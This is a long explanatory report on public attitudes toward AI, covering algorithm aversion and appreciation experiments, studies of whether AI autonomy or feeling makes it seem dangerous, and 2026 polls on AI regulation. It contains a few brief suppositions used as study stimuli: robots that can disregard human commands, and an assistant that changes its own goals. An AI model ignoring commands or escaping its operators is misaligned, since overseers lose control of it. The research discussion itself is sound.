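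To test whether authenticity was the cause, Oktar and Lombrozo had 177 people read about a man facing an important decision. Half read that he thought it extremely important for the choice to reflect his true, authentic self, and half read that he thought this didn't matter at all. On a seven-point scale, the first group agreed more that he should follow his intuition (by 1.36 points) and less that he should base the decision on an AI's recommendation (by 1.70 points) or rely on a human expert (by 1.50 points). Authenticity also reduced support for both kinds of advice in a second experiment with 526 people, which specified whether the decision was about romance, charity or investment.

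People therefore object to AI in such choices largely for the same reason they object to experts, which is that they want to choose for themselves. Even a matchmaking program with feelings would be making the choice for them. If an experiment offers people only an algorithm or their own judgement, this preference will look like resistance to AI, although they might have rejected a human adviser almost as often.

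### When people prefer the algorithm

Researchers have also found the opposite of algorithm aversion. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) had people make an estimate, showed them advice and let them revise it. All participants in an experiment got the same advice, but some thought it came from an algorithm and others thought it came from people. The researchers measured the advice's influence by "weight on advice", the distance people moved towards the advice divided by the distance between it and their first estimate. For example, a person who guesses that someone weighs 143 pounds, sees advice of 163 and settles on 152 has moved 9 of the 20 pounds, a weight on advice of 0.45.

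| What people estimated | Participants | Weight on algorithm's advice | Weight on people's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Next position of songs in the charts | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How much someone would like a possible date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

The difference was moderate in the first experiment (d = 0.42) and about the same for dating (d = 0.44). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 decision-making researchers to predict the dating result. On average, these experts wrongly expected people to give more weight to human advice.

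The dating result seems to contradict the advertisements, where people avoided the algorithm for romance. But in the estimation task, people predicted how a stranger would rate someone, so their own love lives were not at stake. This fits the finding in medicine that people accept AI more readily for others than for themselves. The task also asked for a number, which may have made even attraction seem measurable.

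The studies also differed in who the human was. Patients in the medical experiments compared a computer with a doctor, whereas Logg and colleagues compared an algorithm with ordinary participants. When people could base a bonus payment on either a statistical model's estimate or another participant's, 88 percent chose the model's. When the alternative was their own estimate, 66 percent did. So people may trust algorithms more than strangers but less than experts.

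In the last experiment, 70 US national security professionals and 301 members of the public made forecasts about politics and business. The professionals gave little weight to any advice, so their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice came from an algorithm.

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, which showed that people lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, but forgive similar mistakes in a human. Logg and colleagues point out that before seeing any mistakes, people in those experiments either preferred the algorithm or had no clear preference. Later writers often cited the paper as proof of a general dislike of algorithms, which is a broader claim than its findings support.

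In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) combined 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI to humans (d = 0.27) when they thought it was more capable and saw no need for individual treatment. Without both conditions, they preferred humans (d = 0.50). These conditions explain the results on both weight estimates and patients, and neither is directly about whether AI can feel. Feeling may still matter indirectly, since people who think a task needs empathy will probably rate an unfeeling machine as less capable of it.

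### Do people understand human decisions any better?

People often object that they can't see how an algorithm reaches its decision, though they usually can't see how a judge or a doctor does either. *The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) tested whether people only think they understand human decisions better. In three experiments with about 400 people each, participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood a decision by either a human or an algorithm. Half first had to explain in detail how the human or algorithm reached it.

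| Decision-maker | Rating without explaining | Rating after explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Judge assessing the risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm doing the same | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter assessing video interviews | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm doing the same | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist reading scans | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm doing the same | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Having to explain the decision made people less confident that they understood it, especially when a human had made it. The judge's advantage over the algorithm shrank from 1.39 points to 0.19. The recruiter's shrank from 1.77 to 0.80, so people still felt they understood the recruiter somewhat better than the algorithm. They may have been right, since far more people have been through a job interview than have read a medical scan.

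Bonezzi and colleagues think people fill in the missing steps by imagining how they would decide themselves, and do this more for humans than for machines. In another experiment, people's ratings of how well they understood their own way of judging a defendant correlated more strongly with their ratings for a judge (0.76) than with those for an algorithm (0.48). In a separate experiment, people who first wrote about how they differed from a radiologist were less likely to overestimate how well they understood the radiologist. The same exercise made no clear difference for an algorithm.

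This weakens the transparency argument for human decision-makers, but it doesn't make preferring them unreasonable. A patient can ask a doctor for reasons, and a defendant can appeal a judge's decision. Someone may want a human so that they can question or challenge a decision, but mistakenly say it's because they understand how humans decide.

### Five sources of resistance

*Psychological factors underlying attitudes toward AI tools* (De Freitas, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes five sources of resistance to AI. People may think that AI is opaque, emotionless, rigid or too autonomous, or they may resist it simply because it isn't human.

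Of lack of emotion, rigidity and autonomy, only lack of emotion is directly part of the popular picture of AI. Rigidity is related, since people may think that a machine without intuition cannot adapt to an unusual case, but a system could be flexible without feeling anything. Autonomy conflicts with the picture, because a machine that wants nothing of its own should have no wish to take control. A driver might still resent a car that decides when to brake, even if they don't think the car wants anything.

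Some experiments separate these sources better than others. Longoni and colleagues described medical AI as personalised, which mainly changed how rigid it seemed, so their result is good evidence that rigidity matters. Leaving the final decision to a doctor gives the patient someone who can feel, make an exception and explain, and it also takes control away from the machine, so any of these could explain the patient's relief. Castelo and colleagues made an algorithm seem capable of emotion, which also makes it seem more human, so either change could explain why people then used it more.

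The kind of human review that would satisfy people depends on why they want a human to decide. A person who worries that a machine will be too rigid needs a reviewer with the time and authority to make exceptions. Someone who minds that a machine has no feelings may want to talk to the reviewer. A reviewer who only signs off on the machine's decision would do little for either of them. A person who objects to any nonhuman decision-maker may not be satisfied with any review, however well the machine performs.

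## Does a mind without feeling or instinct seem more dangerous?

People who see AI as clever and unfeeling can still disagree about whether to fear it. Some may conclude that AI will harm people because it has no pity or guilt to restrain it. Others may think that such a capable mind could start to pursue its own ends. Still others may find the picture reassuring, since a machine without desires is only a tool.

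The idea that AI would do harm without remorse follows from the belief that it has no feelings, and the idea that it is merely a tool follows from the belief that it wants nothing. The fear that AI will pursue its own goals contradicts the belief that it wants nothing, so people who have this fear must either have dropped that belief or think that becoming capable gives AI goals.

Experts disagree about whether a machine needs drives to be dangerous, but lay people's beliefs are easier to test. If people fear that AI could do harm without remorse, it should seem more dangerous when they learn that it cannot feel. If they worry that it will pursue its own ends, it should seem more dangerous when it sets its own goals than when it only follows instructions. Pauketat and colleagues varied both feeling and goals in their experiments with Corion, the fictional assistant.

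### What people understand by autonomy and sentience

The researchers first ran three pilot studies with 374 Americans to find out what autonomy and sentience mean to ordinary people. In the first, 124 people defined the words. They linked autonomy with independence, freedom, decisions and control, and sentience with feeling, thinking, awareness and consciousness. In the second, 100 people ranked the capacities belonging to each. For autonomy they chose free will, self-control and the ability to change one's goals. For sentience they emphasised pleasure, pain and moods, but also included self-awareness, human-like intelligence and free will. In the third, 150 people tried out the descriptions of Corion.

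Free will came up for both words. So someone who reads that a machine can feel may assume it can make its own choices, even if the text doesn't mention them.

### Corion with goals, with feelings, or with both

In the first experiment, reading about an autonomous Corion made AI in general seem slightly more harmful. But readers also assumed that this Corion could feel, so the result does not show whether they were worried by its autonomy or its feelings.

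The second experiment, with 256 people, instead varied whether Corion had feelings. Half read that Corion has moods and emotions and felt intense pleasure when a cool breeze came in. The other half read that it felt nothing. As in the other experiments, everyone then read that Corion's boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues stopped. They then rated how harmful AI in general may be, for example to future generations.

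The Corion with feelings made AI seem more harmful (d = 0.32), the opposite of what one would expect if people feared a mind without remorse. But this Corion also seemed more autonomous, by about 37 points out of 100, although the text had not mentioned independence.

To separate the two beliefs, the 741 participants in the third experiment were each told whether Corion was autonomous and whether it was sentient. It could be either, both or neither. The fourth experiment repeated this with 1,451 people but left out the words "autonomy" and "sentience", in case the words themselves might have influenced the answers.

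The autonomous but unfeeling Corion comes closest to the public picture of a mind that can plan and act but not feel. The match is imperfect because this Corion changes its own goals, while many people say AI wants nothing. The Corion with neither autonomy nor feeling still solves problems and summarises information, so it matches the view of AI as a tool.

The table shows effect sizes for each description compared with its opposite. The effect sizes for the last two experiments are calculated from the published test statistics. A minus sign means less support for bans.

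| Experiment | Participants | Autonomy on perceived harm | Sentience on perceived harm | Autonomy on support for bans | Sentience on support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | 0.28 | Not varied | No clear effect | Not varied |
| 2 | 256 | Not varied | 0.32 | Not varied | 0.30 |
| 3 | 741 | 0.24 | No clear effect | No clear effect | −0.15 |
| 4 | 1,451 | 0.11 | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |

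Autonomy raised perceived harm every time the researchers varied it, which supports the idea that people worry about a machine with its own goals. But the effect was weak. In the largest experiment, autonomy explained about 0.3 percent of the variation in answers (partial eta squared of .003). A randomly chosen reader of an autonomous version would rate AI as more harmful than a randomly chosen reader of a non-autonomous version about 53 percent of the time.

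The autonomous but unfeeling Corion never made AI seem reliably more harmful than the Corion with neither autonomy nor feeling, though the difference was nearly reliable in the third experiment. This direct comparison uses only about half of the participants, so it could easily miss such a small difference. There was also no sign that Corion's ability to feel changed how much its autonomy worried people.

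The experiments do not support the idea that people fear AI because it lacks feelings. If that were the reason, the unfeeling versions should have made AI seem more harmful. In the third experiment, the version with both capacities made AI seem most harmful, reliably more so than the version with neither. Pauketat and colleagues also cite earlier research in which an AI that could both think and feel was scarier than one that could do only one. The fourth experiment found no reliable differences between the four versions, and it was large enough to make a difference of more than about 0.17 in either direction between the feeling and unfeeling versions unlikely.

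Still, Corion is a poor test of fears about remorse, because it never does anything dangerous, and its most independent act is to read about wind. Readers who don't imagine anyone getting hurt have no reason to ask whether Corion would feel guilty. A better test would describe an AI that must choose whether to hurt someone, and vary whether it can feel guilt. In the research on moral advice, which comes a little closer, people expected AI advisers to be more willing than human ones to recommend harming one person to save several. They may therefore expect an unfeeling mind to accept harm more easily, at least for a good purpose.

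### Why did feeling raise perceived harm only once?

Pauketat and colleagues suggest that sentience seemed threatening in the second experiment because readers took it to imply autonomy. In the later experiments, the text said whether Corion was autonomous, so readers had less need to guess. If this is right, readers in the second experiment were worried partly about the freedom to act that they thought came with feelings.

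A rough calculation suggests that perceived autonomy explains about half of the rise in perceived harm in the second experiment. In the first experiment, perceived autonomy rose by 63 points and perceived harm by 0.28. At that rate, the second experiment's 37-point rise in autonomy should add about 0.16 to perceived harm, half of the observed 0.32. Chance could account for the rest in a study of 256 people.

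The researchers considered two other explanations. The labels in the third experiment may have clashed with what people already thought sentience meant, but the effect did not return when the fourth experiment dropped the labels. Attitudes may also have changed by the third experiment, which took place after the release of ChatGPT. This remains possible because the researchers did not repeat the second experiment in its original form.

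Across all outcomes combined, sentience had a larger average effect than autonomy (0.90 compared with 0.70). That average is a poor measure of perceived danger because it includes how much mind people saw in Corion, where the effects were very large. Learning that Corion could feel changed what sort of being people thought it was and made them somewhat more concerned about how people treat AI. Of the two, only autonomy consistently made AI seem more harmful.

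### Support for bans

Autonomy had no detectable effect on support for bans on advanced AI, including a global ban on developing "AI-enhanced humans". Reading about a sentient Corion increased support for the bans in the second experiment, reduced it in the third and had no effect in the fourth.

The three results average close to zero when weighted by number of participants, so chance is a simpler explanation than a separate reason for each. It would be easy to invent such reasons, for example that a machine with feelings seemed frightening at first but seemed to deserve protection once readers knew whether it was autonomous.

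The questions may also have been too distant from the story. Someone who found Corion worrying might not see that as a reason to ban enhanced humans. Asking whether assistants like Corion should be allowed would have been a fairer test of whether the description changed people's views on regulation.

### Robots that can disobey

An earlier experiment found stronger signs that autonomy makes people want to limit the technology. In *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) showed Americans a video of robots doing various tasks. They told some viewers that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and others that the robots could only follow commands.

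Viewers of the "autonomous" robots saw robots in general as a greater threat to jobs, resources and safety, and to human identity and distinctiveness. They also opposed robotics research more. Both kinds of threat statistically helped explain this opposition, but the threat to jobs, resources and safety was often more important.

The robots may have affected policy views more than Corion did because they could disobey. Corion switches itself on and changes its task, but readers of the breeze story never see it refuse an order. A machine that ignores commands is much closer to what people fear when they imagine AI pursuing its own ends. The video may also have made the threat more vivid. In addition, opposing robot research is a more natural response to a worrying robot than supporting a ban on enhanced humans.

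But a machine can disobey without wanting anything, as a car with faulty brakes does. Viewers may have worried about robots with their own goals, or just about machines that people can't control. Only the first worry conflicts with the belief that AI wants nothing.

A machine's ability can also make it seem more threatening, though this seems to depend on what the machine looks like. In a related experiment by Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues, people who heard that such robots could outperform humans at physical and mental tasks found a very human-looking robot more threatening than a less human-looking one. People who weren't told this found the two robots about equally threatening. The first claim in the public's picture of AI is that it is better than people at mental work, but most AI systems have no human face, so this result may not apply to them.

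### When a feeling machine is the unsettling one

Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, found that giving a machine feelings makes it more disturbing, which suggests that people aren't disturbed by machines' lack of feelings. They were studying the "uncanny valley", the idea that people like robots more as they become more human-like, until the robots look almost human and seem eerie. Gray and Wegner suspected that these robots seem eerie because their faces suggest they can feel.

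In their first experiment, 120 people watched 12 seconds of video of a robot called Kaspar. Some saw its human-like face, and others saw it from behind, with only the wiring visible. Those who saw the face felt more uneasy and thought the robot more capable of pain and fear, but no more capable of planning or self-control. Unease was low in both groups, at 1.77 and 1.32 on a scale from 1 to 5.

In the second experiment, 45 people saw no face and instead read about a supercomputer that was just very powerful, able to plan and act independently, or able to feel hunger, fear and other emotions. In the third, 44 people read about a man who was normal, unable to plan, or unable to feel. The table shows how uneasy people were on the same scale.

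| Description | Computer | Man |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.22 | 1.88 |
| Computer can plan; man cannot | 1.36 | 1.98 |
| Computer can feel; man cannot | 3.27 | 2.88 |

People were far more uneasy about a computer that could feel than about one that could plan. In a man, a lack of feeling disturbed them. Gray and Wegner conclude that people expect humans to feel and machines not to, and become uneasy when a being violates those expectations. Participants rated the ordinary computer's capacity to feel at 1.03 out of 5, almost the lowest possible score.

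If this is right, the popular picture protects AI from one kind of dislike, because an unfeeling computer doesn't remind people of a psychopath the way an unfeeling man does. People who infer that AI will do harm without remorse may be judging it as they would a person, but these participants apparently did not judge the computer that way.

The effect was huge, but each group had only about 15 people, so its exact size is uncertain. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (Jang, Lee and Song, 2026) reports that later studies also found that people think robots with feelings are eerier than robots that only act, and that robots that only act are eerier than robots presented as tools. But it also cites an analysis of many studies in which appearance often mattered more than feelings. When people could see the machine, a description of its feelings made hardly any difference. So the effect may be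 strongest for AI that people can't see.

### An AI counsellor that talks about its pain

Jang and colleagues tested what happens when an AI itself claims to have feelings. In their study, 193 Korean students had a short scripted session with an AI counsellor called Cure, pictured as either a woman or a faceless robotic device. When discussing a problem such as academic stress, Cure gave plain facts, recounted a hurtful event someone else had told it about, or described the hurt as its own.

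The students rated how close they felt to Cure from 1 to 7. With the robotic picture, closeness rose from 3.25 for plain facts to 4.21 for someone else's story, then fell to 3.45 when Cure spoke of its own pain. With the picture of a woman, closeness rose across the same three messages, from 2.90 to 3.35 to 4.11.

Jang and colleagues think a machine that claims deep feelings conflicts with what people expect of machines, as Gray and Wegner proposed. Students did not find these claims more inappropriate than the other remarks, so inappropriateness probably doesn't explain the drop. But the researchers did not measure eeriness or discomfort, and a student can feel less close to a counsellor without finding it disturbing.

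There is also some doubt about the highest rating, which came from the group with the robotic picture and someone else's story. The researchers removed 21 participants from that group because an unusual number of responses had arrived together and those participants differed from the rest. This may have been the right decision, but it makes the rating less certain. The rise with the woman's picture does not depend on that group, and it suggests that people can welcome talk of feelings from an AI if it looks human.

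### Are unease and expected harm the same thing?

Gray and Wegner asked people how "uneasy", "unnerved" and "creeped out" they felt, while Pauketat and colleagues asked whether AI may harm people. These are different questions. Someone can find a lifelike doll creepy while knowing it can't hurt them, or expect air pollution to kill thousands without finding it creepy.

The results are consistent with unease and expected harm having different causes. A computer that could plan and act independently caused almost no unease, but autonomy made AI seem more harmful. A computer with feelings caused a lot of unease, but feelings did not make AI seem more harmful once the text also said whether it was autonomous. So giving a chatbot an emotional personality might make it seem creepier but not more dangerous, while letting it act without permission might do the reverse.

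The studies can't fully establish this, because they differ in other ways. The people who read about the supercomputer rated their own feelings right after reading. Corion's readers rated AI in general, and a story about one assistant may do little to change someone's view of AI as a whole. A study that measured both reactions to the same machine would resolve this.

Research on robots suggests that the two reactions may sometimes overlap. In *I, Robot*, Müller, Gao and colleagues (2021) showed students photographs of robots ranging from plainly mechanical to almost human. In two studies, with 60 and 67 students, participants rated each robot's agency, its capacity to feel, and the damage it might do to humans and human identity. The correlations with expected damage were all positive, from 0.13 to 0.49, but only seven of the twelve were statistically significant. If anything, students who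 saw more feeling in a robot tended to expect more damage from it.

But "damage" in these studies included harm to relationships between people, so it was partly about a loss of human closeness. The researchers speculate that feelings could make a robot easier to relate to, and that a robot that performs complex mental tasks without feeling anything would be impossible to relate to. This idea is close to the fear of a cold mind, but their correlations do not show it.

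### The fears people state

Surveys can show which outcomes people worry about, but not always why. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in the UK about AI for *Scary Robots* (2019). Before seeing any of the researchers' scenarios, 622 of them explained how they would describe AI to a friend. A quarter of these answers mentioned robots, and nearly 8 percent expressed anxiety, although the question hadn't asked for it. Thirty-six answers were only a short expression of anxiety, such as "scary" or "creepy". "Scary" suggests danger and "creepy" suggests unease, so people may not distinguish between the two reactions.

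The respondents then rated eight possible futures from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), and used a similar scale to rate how likely each one was. The researchers counted scores of 1 to 3 as concern and 8 to 10 as excitement.

| What AI might do | Concerned | Excited | Think it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make people too reliant on machines and replace them in jobs and relationships | 51% | 8% | 35% |
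| Meet people's desires so well that they prefer AI to human company | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| Make computers more powerful than people | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| Enhance bodies until people are more machine than human | 38% | 8% | 12% |
| Provide smarter weapons | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Become the perfect friend | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Improve medicine so much that people could live forever | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Make daily life easier | 13% | 29% | 48% |

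The two greatest worries don't depend on AI having goals or lacking remorse. A program without goals can still replace workers, and people can still come to prefer its company. Even if AI is only a tool, it can do harm through how people use it and how it changes them. The first item on the list covers both jobs and relationships, so it is hard to tell which worried people more.

Nearly half of the respondents were concerned about computers becoming more powerful than people, the idea that comes closest to the fear that AI will pursue its own ends. But the statement included nothing about whether the computers would want power or be able to feel, so a respondent might have imagined a ruthless mind, a machine out of control or simply humans becoming less important.

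The scale also makes people choose between concern and excitement, but people can have strong positive and strong negative views of robots at the same time, as Stapels and Eyssel point out in *Robocalypse?* (2021).

In an earlier British Science Association survey, 36 percent of people saw AI as a threat to humanity's long-term survival, and 46 percent opposed programming robots or AI with a personality (Robohub, *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings*, 2016). The opposition to personality fits Gray and Wegner's finding that people prefer machines without feelings, though some respondents may have objected to being deceived rather than to the personality itself.

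Many stated fears seem to be about control. The eight futures came from *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, in which Cave and Dihal sorted the hopes and fears in 300 works of fiction and nonfiction into four pairs. Each hope is matched with a fear it could turn into if people lost control. For example, an easier life could become one in which nobody needs you.

In the UK survey, about 62 percent of respondents disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. Asked why, some said companies would go ahead whatever ordinary people thought, some said politicians never listen, and others said nothing could stop the technology. They may well have pictured AI as a machine with no wishes of its own, but that was little reassurance if they had no say over the people who build it.

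## Does the picture change support for oversight?

People who feel they have no say over AI companies may want someone else to oversee those companies, and most Americans do want more oversight of AI. Oversight here means rules, audits, safety standards and limits on development, not human review of individual decisions. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini found in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026) that Americans also want human review, at least in healthcare.

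It is harder to establish whether people want oversight because of the kind of mind they think AI has. Someone might support safety standards because they fear a machine with its own goals, distrust the company that built it, or worry that AI will take their job.

### What Americans told pollsters in autumn 2026

Several polls in September and October 2026 asked about oversight. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) presents the results of AP-NORC's interviews with 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, in The Straits Times, covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. Quinnipiac University Poll published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 30 September.

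ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed on 21 October.

| Question | Answer | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| How fast is AI developing in the US? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% | AP-NORC, in Labow |
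| How important is it that the government keeps AI under human control? | Extremely or very: about 80% | AP-NORC, in Labow |
| Would slowing AI development be a good or a bad thing? | Good 55%, bad 13% | Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times |
| Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development? | Support 86%, oppose 9% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| How important is it that the US establishes guardrails for AI? | Very 74%, somewhat 17% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
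| Is the federal government doing enough to regulate AI? | Not enough: about 67%; about right: 22% | ABC/Post/Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH |
| Do you want more or less regulation of AI? | More 66%, less 12% | Navigator Research |

In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, about 81 percent of those who took a side thought a slowdown would be good. They made up 55 percent of all respondents, a much smaller majority than the others, but about a third of respondents were unsure or gave no answer.

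### Would AI do the harm, or people?

In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52 percent of people said they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent said they worried more about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Because people had to pick one, the poll shows only which fear is greater, and many people seem to have both. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September 2026, reports that most Americans worry that AI models acting on their own will harm people, and even more worry about people misusing them.

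Perhaps half of Americans worry mainly about misuse of AI. That fear doesn't require any belief about AI's mind, so it fits the popular picture, and it would give them a reason to want regulation. Beliefs about AI's goals should matter more to the third of Americans who worry mainly about autonomous agents.

Many poll questions mix the two fears. In the Navigator Research survey, the most frequently chosen concern, which 44 percent put in their top two, combined cyberattacks, scams and dangerous weapons with AI threatening humanity. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, but the question left open whether a person would be directing it. Even keeping AI "under human control" could mean stopping a machine from escaping its operators, or just having people, not software, make the important decisions.

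The wording also changes how frightened people seem. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. About two weeks later, 33 percent in the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll saw a high risk of human extinction, compared with 65 percent who saw a high risk to jobs. The two results are compatible because people can be concerned about a disaster they think is unlikely.

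### Support in other countries

Comparable surveys outside the United States are rarer. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025. Respondents rated their agreement that "AI requires regulation" on a scale from 1 to 7. Support was strong in every country, but highest in China, the UK and the US, and lowest in South Africa and India.

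People who saw AI as a high risk supported regulation more, and so did people who knew more about AI. Support was also higher among older, richer and better-educated people. Political ideology and trust in government made no clear difference. The result for knowledge suggests that ignorance of AI is not the main reason people support regulation.

The same survey included a conjoint experiment, in which respondents compared pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing or in war, and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, gave authority to the government or companies, and worked nationally or internationally.

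People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. This gap was about four times as large as their preference for government over company control, or for international over national rules. The preference for safety appeared in all three areas of use, but in China it was too weak to rule out chance. Brazilians slightly preferred to let companies regulate themselves.

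Polls that ask directly about safety and innovation find a much larger gap than 12 points. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports a May 2026 poll of 1,002 registered voters in which 80 percent wanted regulation to prioritise protecting the public and 19 percent wanted it to prioritise innovation. A direct question makes one answer sound more responsible. In the conjoint experiment, people had to weigh three features at once, and both proposals in a pair could have the same aim, so any single preference will look weaker.

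Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people put more weight on safety if they thought AI was risky, hard to predict or likely to affect them personally. But the experiment varied the proposed rules, not people's beliefs about AI, so it doesn't show that those beliefs caused the preference. Some people might describe AI as risky because they already like strict rules.

In the European Union, *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that whether people thought existing EU rules were adequate was among the best predictors of support for legal requirements, and mattered more directly than ideology. But thinking that the rules don't go far enough is almost the same as wanting stronger ones, so the finding is less informative than it sounds.

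### Minds, threats and bans in the AIMS surveys

The AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) surveys measured both support for oversight and beliefs about AI's mind, which is necessary for connecting the two. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports results from three nationally representative US samples: 1,232 people in late 2021, 1,169 in spring 2023 and 1,099 in a supplementary survey in mid-2023.

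In the spring 2023 AIMS survey, people rated AI at 67.1 out of 100 for thinking analytically and 36.5 for having feelings. The gap fits the popular picture, but the score for feelings is far higher than expected from studies in which people rated ChatGPT about the same as a rock. The question covered all robots and AI, so some people may have been thinking of machines more humanlike than ChatGPT.

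The supplementary survey asked about large language models. On average, respondents rated them 31.9 for having feelings, 42.8 for having their own motivations and 44.1 for seeking power. All three scores are below the middle of the scale but, as in Shank and Gott's surveys, people seem less convinced that AI wants nothing than that it feels nothing.

Every ban in the supplementary survey had majority support.

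| Proposed ban | Support |
|---|---|
| Robot-human hybrids | 72.3% |
| AI-enhanced humans | 71.1% |
| Sentience in AI | 69.5% |
| Data centres large enough to train AI smarter than humans | 64.4% |
| Artificial general intelligence smarter than humans | 62.9% |

More people wanted to ban sentient AI than smarter-than-human AI. We would expect the reverse if people wanted bans mainly because they feared a brilliant mind without feelings. Some may be disturbed by a machine that has feelings, as Gray and Wegner's participants were. Others may want to spare it from suffering, since 57.5 percent of people in the spring survey supported welfare standards to protect sentient AI. Answers to the ban question don't show which motive people had.

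Between 2021 and spring 2023, people became more worried about AI without becoming much more inclined to think it can feel. The share who thought AI may harm them personally rose from 50.7 to 58.7 percent, and the share who thought it may harm future generations rose from 69.2 to 74.7 percent. The share who believed that some existing AI is sentient did not change significantly, and ratings of AI's feelings rose by only 3 points. People may still have changed their minds about AI's goals or abilities.

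### How much of this is just agreeing?

The AIMS figures for bans probably overstate how many people have a settled opinion, because people tend to agree with survey statements. In the supplementary survey, 47.9 percent agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction and 57.2 percent agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI. Those figures add up to more than 100 percent, so some people must have agreed with both.

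Similarly, 71.0 percent supported government regulation that slows AI development, but only 48.9 percent said AI was developing too fast.

Worry about the pace appears to have risen by 15 points, from 48.9 percent in the 2023 AIMS survey to 64 percent in AP-NORC's 2026 results, but most of that increase may come from a difference in the answer options. Hardly anyone in the AP-NORC results fell outside the three main answers, while 18.6 percent of the AIMS respondents said they were not sure. Excluding them raises the 2023 figure to about 60 percent.

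Anthis and colleagues also tested whether support depended on hearing only one side. They asked about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, which prominent researchers and executives had called for in an open letter. Support was 69.1 percent when the question presented the arguments for a pause and 65.9 percent when it gave the critics' view instead. The gap should have been larger if people were only going along with the question's wording, so their support for a pause seems to reflect more than that.

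### Why can fear and support go together when a description changes neither much?

People who see more risk in AI usually support more limits on it. Pauketat and colleagues cite earlier research for this finding, including the AIMS surveys. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used the supplementary survey to examine perceived risk alongside trust. In the Corion experiments, people who perceived more harm tended to support bans more (a correlation of about 0.5), but describing Corion as autonomous had no detectable effect on support for bans.

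Part of the explanation is that the description barely changed perceived harm. Even if perceived harm were the whole cause of the correlation, the expected effect on support in the largest experiment would be only d = 0.064 (0.11 × 0.58). By a common rule of thumb, an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect requires about 16/d² people in each of two groups. Here that is about 3,900 per group, or 7,800 in total, but the experiment had 1,451.

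The other possibility is that perceived harm doesn't cause support. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose half of the public dislikes new technology. Of these people, 85 percent think AI is harmful and 85 percent support a ban. In the other half, both figures are 15 percent. Within each half, the two opinions are unrelated.

When the two halves of the example are combined, about 75 percent of the people who think AI is harmful support a ban, compared with about 25 percent of those who don't. The correlation is 0.49, close to what Pauketat and colleagues found. But in this example only dislike of technology makes people support the ban, so a description that convinced everyone that AI is harmful would not increase support for it.

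A tendency to agree with statements could have the same effect as dislike of technology, because Corion's readers answered the questions about harm and bans on the same agreement scale. In an exploratory analysis of the largest experiment, Pauketat and colleagues found some evidence that seeing AI as autonomous led people to see it as more harmful, but no evidence that it led them to support bans. Because the expected effect is so small, not finding one on support for bans is only weak evidence against a causal link.

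In the study by Złotowski and colleagues, the robots that could disobey commands did increase opposition to robotics research, so beliefs about what a machine does can change at least some views about limits.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) describes an experiment that deals more directly with feeling. Members of the public and AI researchers imagined working at a technology company and having come to believe that its most advanced model has subjective experience. Participants received different information about safeguards and said how much they would support the project. Because everyone imagined holding the same belief, the experiment can show whether safeguards affect support, but not whether the belief does.

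### When nearly everyone agrees

When 86 percent of people support a rule, differences in their beliefs about AI can't explain much of the difference in their support. Suppose, in another invented example, that exactly half of 1,000 people believe AI has goals of its own, and all 500 of them support the rule. This makes the belief's apparent effect as large as possible. The table shows how many of the other 500 must also support the rule for overall support to reach each level.

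| Overall support | Support among believers | Support among the others | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| 70% | 100% | 40% | 60 points |
| 86% | 100% | 72% | 28 points |
| 91% | 100% | 82% | 18 points |

If half the public thinks AI has goals and 86 percent of the public supports the rule, at least 72 percent of the people who think AI has no goals must support it too. The correlation between the belief and support is then at most about 0.40. The real gap in support between the two groups will be smaller than this limit allows, because some believers always oppose a rule for other reasons. If 90 percent of believers and 82 percent of the others supported it, overall support would still be 86 percent, and knowing what someone believes would hardly help predict their answer.

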